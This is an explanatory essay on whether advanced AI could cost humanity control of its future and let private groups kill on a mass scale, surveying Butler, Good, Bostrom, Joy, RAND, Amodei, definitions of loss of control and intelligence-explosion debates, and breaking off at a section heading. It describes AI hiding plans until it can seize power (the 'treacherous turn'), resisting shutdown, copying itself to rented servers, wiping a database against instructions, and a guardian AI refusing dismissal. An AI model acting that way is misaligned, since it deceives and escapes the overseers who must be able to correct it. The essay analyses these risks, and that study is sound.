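# Could Advanced AI Cost Humanity Control of Its Future and End the State's Monopoly on Mass Violence?

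## Two claims about advanced AI and where they come from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that takes thought when people do it, such as translating, programming or planning. As these systems have improved, researchers, officials and AI companies have raised two worries. One is that AI systems more capable than people could leave humanity unable to decide its own future. The other is that AI could give others the ability to kill on a large scale, which only states have now.

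Humanity controls its future if it can choose goals, reliably reach them, and change course when it wants to. Mass violence is violence that can kill thousands of people or more in one attack or campaign. This definition concerns what a group is able to do, whereas Max Weber's definition of the state concerns who may legitimately use force.

People often run the claims together, since a dangerously clever machine appears in both. Four short cases show that they are independent.

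- Both hold. Governments let AI systems run ministries, banks and armies until no official can overrule them, and meanwhile a sect uses a downloaded AI model to make and release a plague.
- Only the claim about control holds. Governments drift into the same dependence, but a few firms guard their models well and no private group ever gets hold of such a weapon. Armies still belong to states. People no longer steer the states.
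- Only the claim about violence holds. AI never gets beyond the level of a good laboratory tutor, and it follows instructions. Anyone can have a copy. Small groups kill on a scale that once took an army, yet voters and governments go on choosing what to do about it.
- Neither holds. Progress stalls, or companies and governments find safeguards that work, and AI remains a useful tool in the hands of institutions much like today's.

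The two claims are separate, since humanity could lose control of its future while states kept their monopoly on mass violence. That would have to happen through gradual drift, because if AI systems seized power by force, they would hold the weapons and the state's monopoly would end along with human control.

### The basic terms

Superhuman AI outperforms the best people at nearly all mental work, and is usually called "superintelligence" when the margin is wide. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower and vaguer standard, meaning human-level ability or better across a wide variety of mental tasks. The claim about control requires AI near the superhuman level, at least in the versions where machines outmanoeuvre their makers. The claim about violence does not, because an AI system no better than a competent microbiologist might be enough if it were patient and available to everybody.

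Most people first encountered AI as chatbots, which answer a question and stop. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or other programs. If a program crashes, a chatbot will suggest a cause, while an agent will open the files, change them, run the program, and try something else if it still crashes. A person has to act on a chatbot's advice before it has any effect, and agents remove that check.

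An AI system is misaligned when its aims or behaviour differ from what its developers and users intend. A system can be misaligned without being malicious. Developers train a modern system on huge amounts of text and practice tasks rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they find out what it has learned to do by testing it.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are public. Anyone can download, run and modify it, so its maker cannot withdraw it. A company that keeps its weights private can close a customer's account or block answers about pathogens, but users of an open-weight model can run it without filters or monitoring.

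### Machines that take over

The claim that humanity could lose control to machines is older than the computer. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, signed "Cellarius". The letter applies the new theory of evolution to engines and clocks. Butler reasoned that machines were improving far faster than animals or people and would eventually be to people what people are to horses and dogs. He expected this captivity to be comfortable, because the machines would need humans to feed and repair them. He also proposed destroying every machine at once, and argued that anyone who thought this impossible was conceding that human servitude had already begun.

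Butler was at least half joking. He reworked the idea in the novel *Erewhon* (1872), where the writer of a fictional treatise fears no existing machine, only the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing. People who worry about AI today likewise worry mostly about the direction and speed of change, so pointing to the failings of this year's system does not answer their concern.

Alan Turing, who laid the mathematical foundations of computing, cited Butler's novel by name. In a 1951 BBC talk he said that once machine thinking began, it would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In another talk that year he put the danger within the next thousand years, and added that the species would feel humbled even if it kept the machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments. Some historians read these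 remarks as a joke at the expense of self-important intellectuals, though Turing may have meant them as a forecast as well.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism by which machines could leave human intelligence far behind. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this would lead to an "intelligence explosion." The explosion depends on a further assumption, still disputed, that designing a successor does not get much harder for each new generation.

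Good called such a machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that writers who quote the passage usually drop the proviso. They also drop the paper's opening line, in which Good said that human survival depended on building the machine early. In Good (1962), he wanted there eventually to be a single such machine, under the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict. By 1998 he had changed his mind. Barrat found an unread biographical note in which Good, writing of himself in the third person, suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

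The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these scattered remarks into a book-length argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). It starts with a comparison to gorillas, reproduced on the Oxford Martin School's page for the book. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom then asks what happens when an AI's goal is slightly wrong. Suppose its final goal is to please its sponsor, and it works out that the surest way is to turn the sponsor into a grinning idiot. If the AI already has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that any attempt to stop it would fail, it goes ahead. If not, it may hide the plan until it has one. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". Good behaviour during testing would therefore be weak evidence about behaviour later, and much of the current research on AI safety tries to get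 round that problem.

### Weapons that anyone could make

The fear that private groups might match the killing power of states developed in response to the atomic bomb. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only states have produced, so officials worried mainly about theft and sale. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the US Congress began to pay for securing and dismantling its weapons, partly to keep them away from private groups. This remedy suited the danger because guarding the material secures most of what a terrorist would need.

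Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that this remedy was running out. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, he wrote, and chemical and biological programmes had required large-scale activity. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, and he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for the result. He added that self-replication increased the danger, because an engineered organism can copy itself whereas a bomb goes off once.

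Joy held both claims. His unease began in 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil and heard him discuss the future of robots. A passage in Kurzweil's forthcoming book troubled him most. It described people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is so complex and so dependent on them that switching them off "would amount to suicide". This would happen without people deliberately handing over power or machines revolting. Joy learned only when he turned the page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but that the passage deserved an answer. He also remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

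That remark contains almost all of the later argument about AI. If knowledge is the only barrier left, then a machine that supplies knowledge to anyone who asks removes it. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay posted on a web forum, makes a more general version of the argument from two premises, that AI can help design cheap and highly lethal weapons and that the price of the software that does so will keep falling. It concludes that letting powerful AI proliferate would soon "democratize means of mass destruction" unless governments stepped in first. The second premise is easier to accept than the first. A group that has a design must still obtain materials, build the weapon and avoid the police.

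### RAND's five problems

By 2025 the two worries were appearing side by side in official settings. Jim Mitre (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, presented *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* as evidence to a US Senate subcommittee. He had set out the ideas a month earlier in a paper with his colleague Joel Predd. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could, at the touch of a button, match a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent. He then listed five ways in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause problems for national security.

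1. Wonder weapons. One country suddenly gains a decisive capability, for example a first cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back.
2. Systemic shifts. AGI changes the general terms of military competition, such as whether it is easier to hide or to find, and favours the countries that adopt it best.
3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI acts as a "malicious mentor" that explains to untrained people the specific steps towards a dangerous weapon.
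4. Artificial entities. An AGI acts with enough independence to count as an actor on the world stage, and in the extreme resists attempts to turn it off.
5. Instability. The race for AGI itself raises the risk of war, because governments act on what they believe about a rival's progress and may believe wrongly.

In Mitre's list of five problems, the claim about violence is third and the claim about control is fourth. The other three concern rivalry between states. Mitre presented each problem as something that might happen, without giving probabilities, and offered the list as a test of whether a defence strategy had considered the possibilities. He granted that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but said AI agents may start to help nonexperts with the building too. He also advised the government to plan ahead for a loss of control. According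 to NSI's summary of a later talk (2025) on the same five problems, he stressed that progress on one could make another worse. For instance, giving the strongest models only to a few trusted bodies might keep them from terrorists but speed up the race between states.

### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, arrived at a similar list through a thought experiment in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He starts with what he calls powerful AI, which is close to superhuman AI as defined above. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and works alone on tasks that last days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The machines that trained it can also run millions of copies at once,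 working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei asks us to suppose that such a country appeared around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman and taking ten mental steps for every one the rest of the world takes. He names five things a national security adviser should worry about. The country might have hostile aims of its own, which he calls autonomy risks. It might follow orders, like a nation of mercenaries, and so serve terrorists. A dictator or a company might own it and use it to seize power. It might trade peacefully but still put huge numbers of people out of work or concentrate wealth. And it might change the world so fast that it causes instability in other ways.

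The first three worries share one premise about ability but differ over whom the geniuses obey. If they obey nobody, humanity may lose control. If they obey anyone who rents them, the state may lose its monopoly on mass violence. If they obey a single owner, that owner may gain power over everyone else. Amodei treats these questions separately, and when he discusses terrorism he assumes that the autonomy problem has been solved. Solving it would not remove the threat of terrorism, because a poisoner would want an AI system that follows instructions perfectly.

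Amodei's argument about violence builds on Joy, whom he quotes. Mass killing takes ability and motive, and few people have both, because a person able to make a plague usually has long training, a career and a lot to lose. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was a rare exception. It had skilled members, yet its 1995 sarin nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed only 14 people, though it injured hundreds. Amodei fears that AI could give an angry, unskilled loner the abilities of a trained virologist.

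He is more guarded than Good or Bostrom about the loss of control. He rejects the view that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, because he thinks people who hold it mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and he says the odds of coming through safely are good. But he thinks training is unpredictable enough for something to go badly wrong, and that the "country" would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to.

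The thought experiment assumes that the geniuses exist and considers what would follow, so it gives no reason to expect them. Amodei bases that expectation on the past decade's steady improvement, which he admits may not continue. The word "country" also suggests a population with a common purpose, while his definition says only that the copies can cooperate if needed. Fifty million assistants working on unrelated errands for unrelated customers would be much less alarming. Amodei responds elsewhere in the essay that systems trained by similar methods, perhaps from a handful of base models, could fail in the same way at the same time. This is plausible and should be tested by experiment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings, which seems fair given how old the warnings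 are.

Two abilities in Amodei's definition, proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software, had begun to appear in real systems when he published the essay in January 2026. He wrote that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. Three years earlier, he recalled, AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic. AI has since improved at both theorem proving and coding, but no publicly available system yet outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

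## What it means for humanity to control its own future

Amodei thinks a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for a large population of highly capable AI systems, would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world. What people would lose if it succeeded is harder to say, because "control" can mean two things. People control an AI system when they can direct it, correct it and switch it off. They control their own future when they can decide how they want to live and are able to live that way. Most writing about AI concerns the first kind of control and assumes that the second depends on it.

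Control over the things around us is worth having because of what it lets us do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry even after a great harvest. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. If litigants swamped a court with fake evidence made by AI, the judges could no longer reliably find out what happened, even though every AI system involved did exactly as its user asked. People can also lose control of an AI system without any effect on humanity's future, as Air Canada briefly did when its chatbot offered customers discounts against company policy.

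### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to reach them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A lottery winner did not control the draw, because the same ticket would almost always lose. Nobody can lose control of travelling faster than light, because it was never attainable. The reliability required depends on the goal and on who sets it.

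Anyone who is in control, whether a person, a company or a country, needs four things.

- **Goals they can set and change.** A job applicant who keeps failing can apply elsewhere, or decide to retire early instead. Someone stuck with goals from the past lacks control, however efficiently they pursue them.
- **A working control loop.** They must sense what is going on, decide what to do, act, and then look again to see what changed. The decisions can only be as good as the decider's picture of the surroundings.
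- **Enough capacity to respond.** The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a strong heater whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year. A democracy lacks it if elections come too far apart to remove a dangerous leader.
- **Aligned parts.** A delivery company cannot steer every truck, so it needs drivers who want to arrive on time. It doesn't matter if a driver would also like to learn the guitar, provided the practice happens after work.

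The payments company Klarna fell short on capacity. Its AI assistant handled a reported 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Klarna slowed its hiring, and service on unusual cases then got much worse. The chief executive admitted the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna had lost some control, but it could still notice the problem and reverse the decision.

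The requirements also conflict with each other. A company that gives its drivers more discretion can cope with more surprises, but it also gives them more chances to work against it. Similarly, giving AI agents more freedom makes them more useful but harder to supervise.

Chin and colleagues define control relative to a goal. They use a function f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is the arrangement of people, tools and rules used to pursue it. The function returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the arrangement has a high chance of reaching it. Someone controls g if they have access to some s for which f(g, s) is "yes". A shepherd with a dog, for example, controls where the flock goes but not where each sheep puts its feet. Someone is in control in general if f(g, s) is "yes" for every pair of goal and arrangement they actually choose.

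That general version is flawed because it would count a prisoner who has learned to want only the meals the prison serves as being in control, along with a species that had learned to want only what its machines allowed. Chin and colleagues treat the closing off of humanity's options as an extreme loss of control, which seems right, but their function doesn't give that result. Control of the future has to depend on how many worthwhile goals are within reach as well as on how often people reach the goals they choose.

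### Whether humanity ever had control

Humanity doesn't fit this account of control neatly, because it has no central authority, agreed list of goals or designed control loop. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and copying one another. Still, Chin and colleagues point to one case in which the whole species went through the loop. Scientists detected that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, the bans took effect, and the layer began to recover. They also think humanity has survived its mistakes partly because its many institutions failed at different times and for unrelated reasons. They worry that AI is eroding this protection. By late 2025, three companies held an estimated 88 percent of the market for business access to language models, so one shared blind spot could affect many decisions at once.

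The engineer Edward A. Lee doubts that humanity has any control to lose. In Lee (2021), *Are We Losing Control?*, he calls the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd". In his view, technology evolves much as living things do, with engineers supplying the mutations. He cites the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that boat builders in Brittany copy the fishing boats that come back and never those that sink, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Likewise, Lee suggests, teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its programmers did. Lee (2024), *Are We In Control?*, argues that even if every designer made ethical choices, this would give little assurance of good results. One could add that markets, wars and luck have always pushed history in directions nobody chose.

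Much of this is true. Nobody ever had total control, and probably nobody chose the present course of AI as a whole. But Lee also holds that incentives, penalties and public education can nudge technology, and that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. A crew that can bring a supertanker to the port it wants through small corrections controls the ship in Chin and colleagues' sense. They give a similar reply to social theorists who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a society and never command it, arguing that control over a society mostly means watching how it works and adjusting its conditions until things improve.

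The objection is right that humanity cannot lose a mastery it never had, so the worry has to be about losing something more modest, namely people's ability to notice that things are going badly and change them. That ability is patchy, slow and very unequally shared, but it is still very valuable, and its weakness is no reason to think it is safe. Lee seems to see this, since in Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020), an article about his book, he grants that people afraid of losing control of AI will not be reassured to hear that they never had it.

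### How loss of control is defined for AI

Some failures of control, such as a person missing a train or a government losing an election, are not catastrophes. According to Chin and colleagues, the important question about any failure of control is whether its effects die down or keep growing. Definitions of loss of control written specifically for AI differ more on this question than on any other.

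The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, defines loss of control broadly, as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term much more narrowly. It covers only AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

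They write that loss of control would require AI systems that are able to undermine control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and are in a position to do so. They report that some experts take this risk seriously, including the possibility of human extinction, while others find it implausible. In February they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but well below the level needed for loss of control. In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote in the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research that control-undermining behaviour had become a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning of loss of control.

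The Safety Report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, in which AI systems work against their overseers. A footnote mentions the passive kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), writers also disagree about whether losing control is a harm in itself or just a dangerous condition, like driving with failed brakes on an empty road.

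Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to clarify what counts as loss of control. They noted that a coding agent wiping a company's live database against explicit instructions would qualify under the EU code but not under the Safety Report. They also criticised the report's 2025 edition, which required "no clear path to regaining control", for leaving it unclear whether a very difficult recovery would count. The 2026 edition resolves this by including cases where recovery is extremely costly.

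Their own proposal grades events by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, which is an American threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.
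- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be, as with human extinction.

To draw these lines, Stix and colleagues read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted existing definitions, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate the damage in dollars. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the scenarios ended in extinction. The method is weaker than the grades suggest, because the same dollar estimate was used for severity and persistence, so both axes of the chart show the same number. They also left out human disempowerment as too uncertain. A dollar estimate would probably miss it anyway, because people could grow richer every year while losing any say in what happens next.

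In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales separates power over people, the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power to do things. A good basketball coach has legitimate power over the players, who accept it because it serves them. Power over people that lacks this sort of legitimacy is *domination*. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's power to build decent lives, with food, shelter, friends and some purpose. *Disenfranchisement* occurs when humans as a species stop influencing the decisions that shape civilisation.

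One party can dominate only if another is dominated, but a party can become more capable without taking power from anyone else. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains wealth and leaves other people more able to live as they please. AI systems could therefore become enormously capable without disempowering anybody. Concluding that they would disempower people requires a further argument for why they would turn their abilities against people or resist correction.

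### Four hard cases

The definitions come apart when applied to particular situations.

| Case | Is AI outside anyone's control? | Grade by damage | Form of disempowerment | Goals out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system escapes and its makers shut it down within a day | Only briefly | Deviation, if the damage stays small | None | Few or none |
| Nobody can run the power grid without AI | No, while it follows instructions | None until it fails | None yet | Running the grid without AI |
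| One dictator rules with obedient AI | No | Off the scale | Domination, by a person | Most political goals, for everyone else |
| A kind AI guardian runs the world and nobody can dismiss it | Yes | None, if it does no harm | Disenfranchisement, and arguably domination | Removing the guardian |

The escape is harder to classify than it seems, because the harm can continue after the AI system is shut down. Under persistence, Stix and colleagues count both how hard it is to stop the system and how hard it is to stop whatever it has set in motion. A system that copies itself to a rented server is a near miss if an engineer deletes the copy within a few hours. But if it has tricked a laboratory into releasing a virus in that time, the epidemic continues after every copy is gone. Regulators have good reason to want reports of both, which is an argument for the EU's low bar. The Safety Report's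 higher bar is a better fit for the claim that humanity could lose control of its future.

Engineers already rely on computers to run large power grids, and few people call that a loss of control. The operators still decide who gets electricity, and they can replace a faulty program. They start to lose control when they can no longer tell the AI's good decisions from its bad ones, or when no rival system or trained crew could take over before food spoiled. Stix and colleagues call a society in this position vulnerable, because AI systems have enough access to cause a disaster and need only a trigger. That trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. The Kaczynski passage that troubled Joy described a society that had reached this point with all its machines. A society can get there gradually, without an AI takeover.

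The dictator's case shows that people can control AI without humanity controlling its future. It is not a loss of control in the Safety Report's sense, because the AI obeys. Nor is it disenfranchisement for Bales, because a human being still shapes civilisation, even if only by whim. These definitions reasonably keep two problems apart, but it would be strange to say that humanity still controls its future when one person rules some eight billion others. Chin and colleagues insist on asking who is in control, and at what level. "Humanity" should mean people at large, with some means of replacing whoever decides for them. Rule by a few people using AI then ends humanity's control just as an AI takeover would. The remedies differ, though, because research that makes AI more obedient protects against a takeover but would also help the dictator.

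A benevolent AI guardian is the hardest case, because people might be better off under it. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could handle hard problems so much better that handing decisions to it would increase people's effective control. This is a persuasive case for delegation, since people already delegate surgery and air traffic control and get more of what they want as a result. But it doesn't show that the delegation should be irrevocable. Even a kind guardian that runs the world disenfranchises humanity in Bales's sense, because an AI system has replaced people in the main role of deciding how society develops. It may also dominate them. Bales, following a line of thought in political philosophy, allows that the mere ability to override people can amount to domination even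 if nobody ever uses it. Others hold that power used for people's benefit does not dominate them. Unlike basketball players who come to distrust their coach, though, people could not leave the guardian.

People keep control of their future under a benevolent AI guardian only if it would step down when they made a considered, lasting demand that it do so. If it would refuse, its kindness does not extend to disagreements about its own position, and people have only its judgement to rely on if it is wrong or changes. A wise guardian might refuse only when leaving would be a disaster, but nobody outside it could check that. Samuel Butler expected people to live comfortably under machines, but he still described their condition as captivity.

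All this assumes that people are entitled to dismiss the guardian. Chin and colleagues discuss an objection by Nyholm, who denies that more control is always better. Self-control is usually good, but control over others often isn't. Slavery is the clearest example, and some kinds of control over AI might be wrong for similar reasons. Chin and colleagues reply that their notion of control doesn't require controlling AI systems, since people can keep control of what they care about without doing so. This reply works for systems of modest power but fails for the guardian, because people cannot control their future under it unless they can overrule it.

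A better answer is to compare control over AI to voters' control over public officials. Voters can remove a president without owning one, and few people think this wrongs the president. Humanity could claim the same right over powerful AI systems and still leave them a good deal of freedom. Nyholm's objection still applies to the more ambitious goal of building minds that obey every order. If such systems had interests of their own, controlling them this way might seriously wrong them.

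## The argument that superhuman AI would escape human control

Voters can remove a president partly because no president can outthink or outnumber them. Many AI researchers doubt that people would have the same power over superhuman AI. Their argument has four premises.

1. AI systems will far exceed people in the abilities that bring power, such as research, planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. Some of these systems will have aims that people did not intend.
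3. People will fail to notice this, or fail to correct it, in time.
4. The systems will have the means to overpower human opposition.

If all four premises are true, some AI systems will pursue aims that nobody chose, and nobody will be able to stop them. That is a disaster only if those aims give a system reason to resist people or take power from them, and much of the dispute over premise 2 is about whether they would.

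Modest doubts about each premise can make the conclusion less likely than not. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about 41 percent. But the later premises tend to be more likely if the earlier ones are true, because people will find it hard to check what AI is doing if it is far more capable than they are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has put his own numbers on a similar chain of premises.

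### How far ahead AI could get

The classic case for premise 1 is Good's intelligence explosion. Whether it happens depends on which grows faster, the machines' research ability or the research needed for each further improvement. The research needed grows because designers find the easy improvements first. Suppose an AI system needs twelve months to double its own ability, and each later doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the one before. Because the system now works twice as fast, the second doubling takes nine months and the third just under seven, and even an endless series of doublings would finish within four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, and there is no explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) accordingly holds that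 an explosion requires AI to improve itself faster than new ideas get harder to find.

Bostrom wrote the race as a fraction. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power", meaning skilled design effort, divided by "recalcitrance", meaning the effort that each further gain takes. In one illustration the system's own effort grows in step with its intelligence I, the outside designers' effort stays constant, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so progress gets easier as the system gets smarter. If I equals 1 when the system contributes as much as all its outside designers together, then

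dI/dt = k × I × (1 + I)

where k is a constant that sets the pace. If the outside designers alone would have doubled the system's intelligence every 18 months, it now doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 and reaches infinity at 18. No real quantity reaches infinity, so the formula must fail somewhere, and the dispute is over where.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that the argument fails at an early step. Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance, the idea that AI would become easier to improve, was Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. Thorstad replies that the doubling took more and more effort. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept pace only by adding enormous amounts of money and staff. The productivity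 of drug research also fell, from more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and he expects AI researchers to face the same growing difficulty.

Thorstad also thinks bottlenecks would slow AI's improvement. If nine-tenths of the steps in a process become instant and the rest don't change, the process runs only ten times faster. Some of the slow steps are physical, such as mining, building factories and generating power. The best transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, which leaves little room to shrink them. Performance also doesn't grow in proportion to hardware. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential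 growth in computing power brought only linear gains. As a warning about extrapolation, Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if past trends continued. He concludes that the claim of rapid AI growth is extraordinary and needs far better evidence than its defenders have offered.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligence always brings proportionately more skill at designing intelligence. As evidence, he pointed to the gap between what Turing designed and what an average person would have designed. Thorstad answers that a single example from the dawn of computing, when easy ideas were still available, is weak evidence about the hundredth generation of machines. Other critics doubt that a system could reliably tell whether a change to itself was an improvement. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries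 Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists this objection alongside complaints about the rhetoric of people who predict extinction.

These are good objections to a sustained explosion, but premise 1 doesn't require one. Thorstad argues against the claim that machines will exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He grants that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and people could lose control to systems only that far ahead. Linear gains are also enough in a contest. A chess program whose rating climbs by the same amount every year still overtakes the world champion and then stays ahead.

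Thorstad also invited his opponents to produce a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and there is now a fairly good candidate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the best Claude model managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. The doubling time has shortened from seven months to about four. Much of this progress came from more chips and more staff, so the trend doesn't prove that AI is improving itself. But it does show that AI is improving very fast, and premise 1 doesn't depend on how.

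*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objected that no system had ever shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement, and that every experiment had levelled off after a cycle or two. A year later, this is still true of full self-improvement, since people continue to set the direction of research at the leading companies. But the objection is weaker now because AI does much of the remaining work. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls the night in 2023 when he and a colleague concluded that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter" than people in their lifetime. Premise 1 seems likely to hold in its modest form, and the argument depends more on when AI surpasses people than on how large the gap eventually becomes.

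### Aims nobody intended

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that handing science over to machines would lead either to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that developers can train a system to say some things and not others, but have no method, even in theory, of making it care about what people value. It compares such a system to a psychopath who knows the rules but follows them only when it suits him.

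Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, argue from evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, which gave humans a taste for sweetness, and people later invented sweeteners with no calories. Someone who knew only the selection pressure would have been unlikely to predict this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems preferences that similarly match the developers' wishes during training but diverge from them once a system has more options. They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone.

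Most writers who argue that an AI's strange aims would become dangerous rely on two ideas from Bostrom. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final aim, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. Instrumental convergence means that nearly every final aim makes the same few intermediate aims useful. Whether a system's aim is to cure cancer or count grains of sand, it will do better if it survives, keeps its aim, becomes smarter, and gains better technology and more resources. Companies already behave a little like this. A firm that seeks only profit may still acquire political influence and become secretive, because both help it make money.

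The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested this reasoning in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by asking which choices would tend to be rational for an agent with randomly chosen desires. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or keep more options open later. He found no such bias towards the other things on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

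If one path leaves a hundred outcomes open and another leaves only one, an agent with random preferences will find its favourite outcome on the first path 100 times in 101, so it will usually prefer to keep its options open. But an attempt to seize power might fail, which gives a risk-averse agent a reason not to try. The agent may also be able to get what it wants without seizing power. The incentive to seize power is therefore much stronger for a system that would almost certainly succeed, so the dangerous form of premise 2 relies on premise 4.

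Other philosophers attack the orthogonality thesis. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that Bostrom's case uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, the machine that surpasses people has general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's aims, while the machine that pursues a silly aim forever is only good at finding means to ends. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that greater general intelligence might also bring better moral reasoning. Perhaps it would, but psychopaths, who can understand morality without being moved by it, are a fair reply to both arguments. A system could understand morality better than any person does and still not act on it, unless its training had also given it the motivation.

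Amodei objects to the picture of an AI system that pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency. He says Anthropic's researchers have found, from working with real models, that they are far more complicated and pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the human writing they learn from. Yudkowsky has replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples would treat people just as badly as one that wants only paperclips.

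Yudkowsky is right about aims without a limit, where more is always better and only results count. But people have many aims that they can satisfy and many things they refuse to do whatever the result, and a system trained on human writing might pick up both. Carlsmith similarly argues, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that alien motives in a system don't logically imply doom. But complicated motives don't guarantee safety either. Many psychologically complex people have taken power when they could, which may be why Amodei himself still thinks something could go badly wrong. Some systems will almost certainly have unintended aims, but no current theory can settle whether those aims will favour taking power.

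### Noticing and correcting it in time

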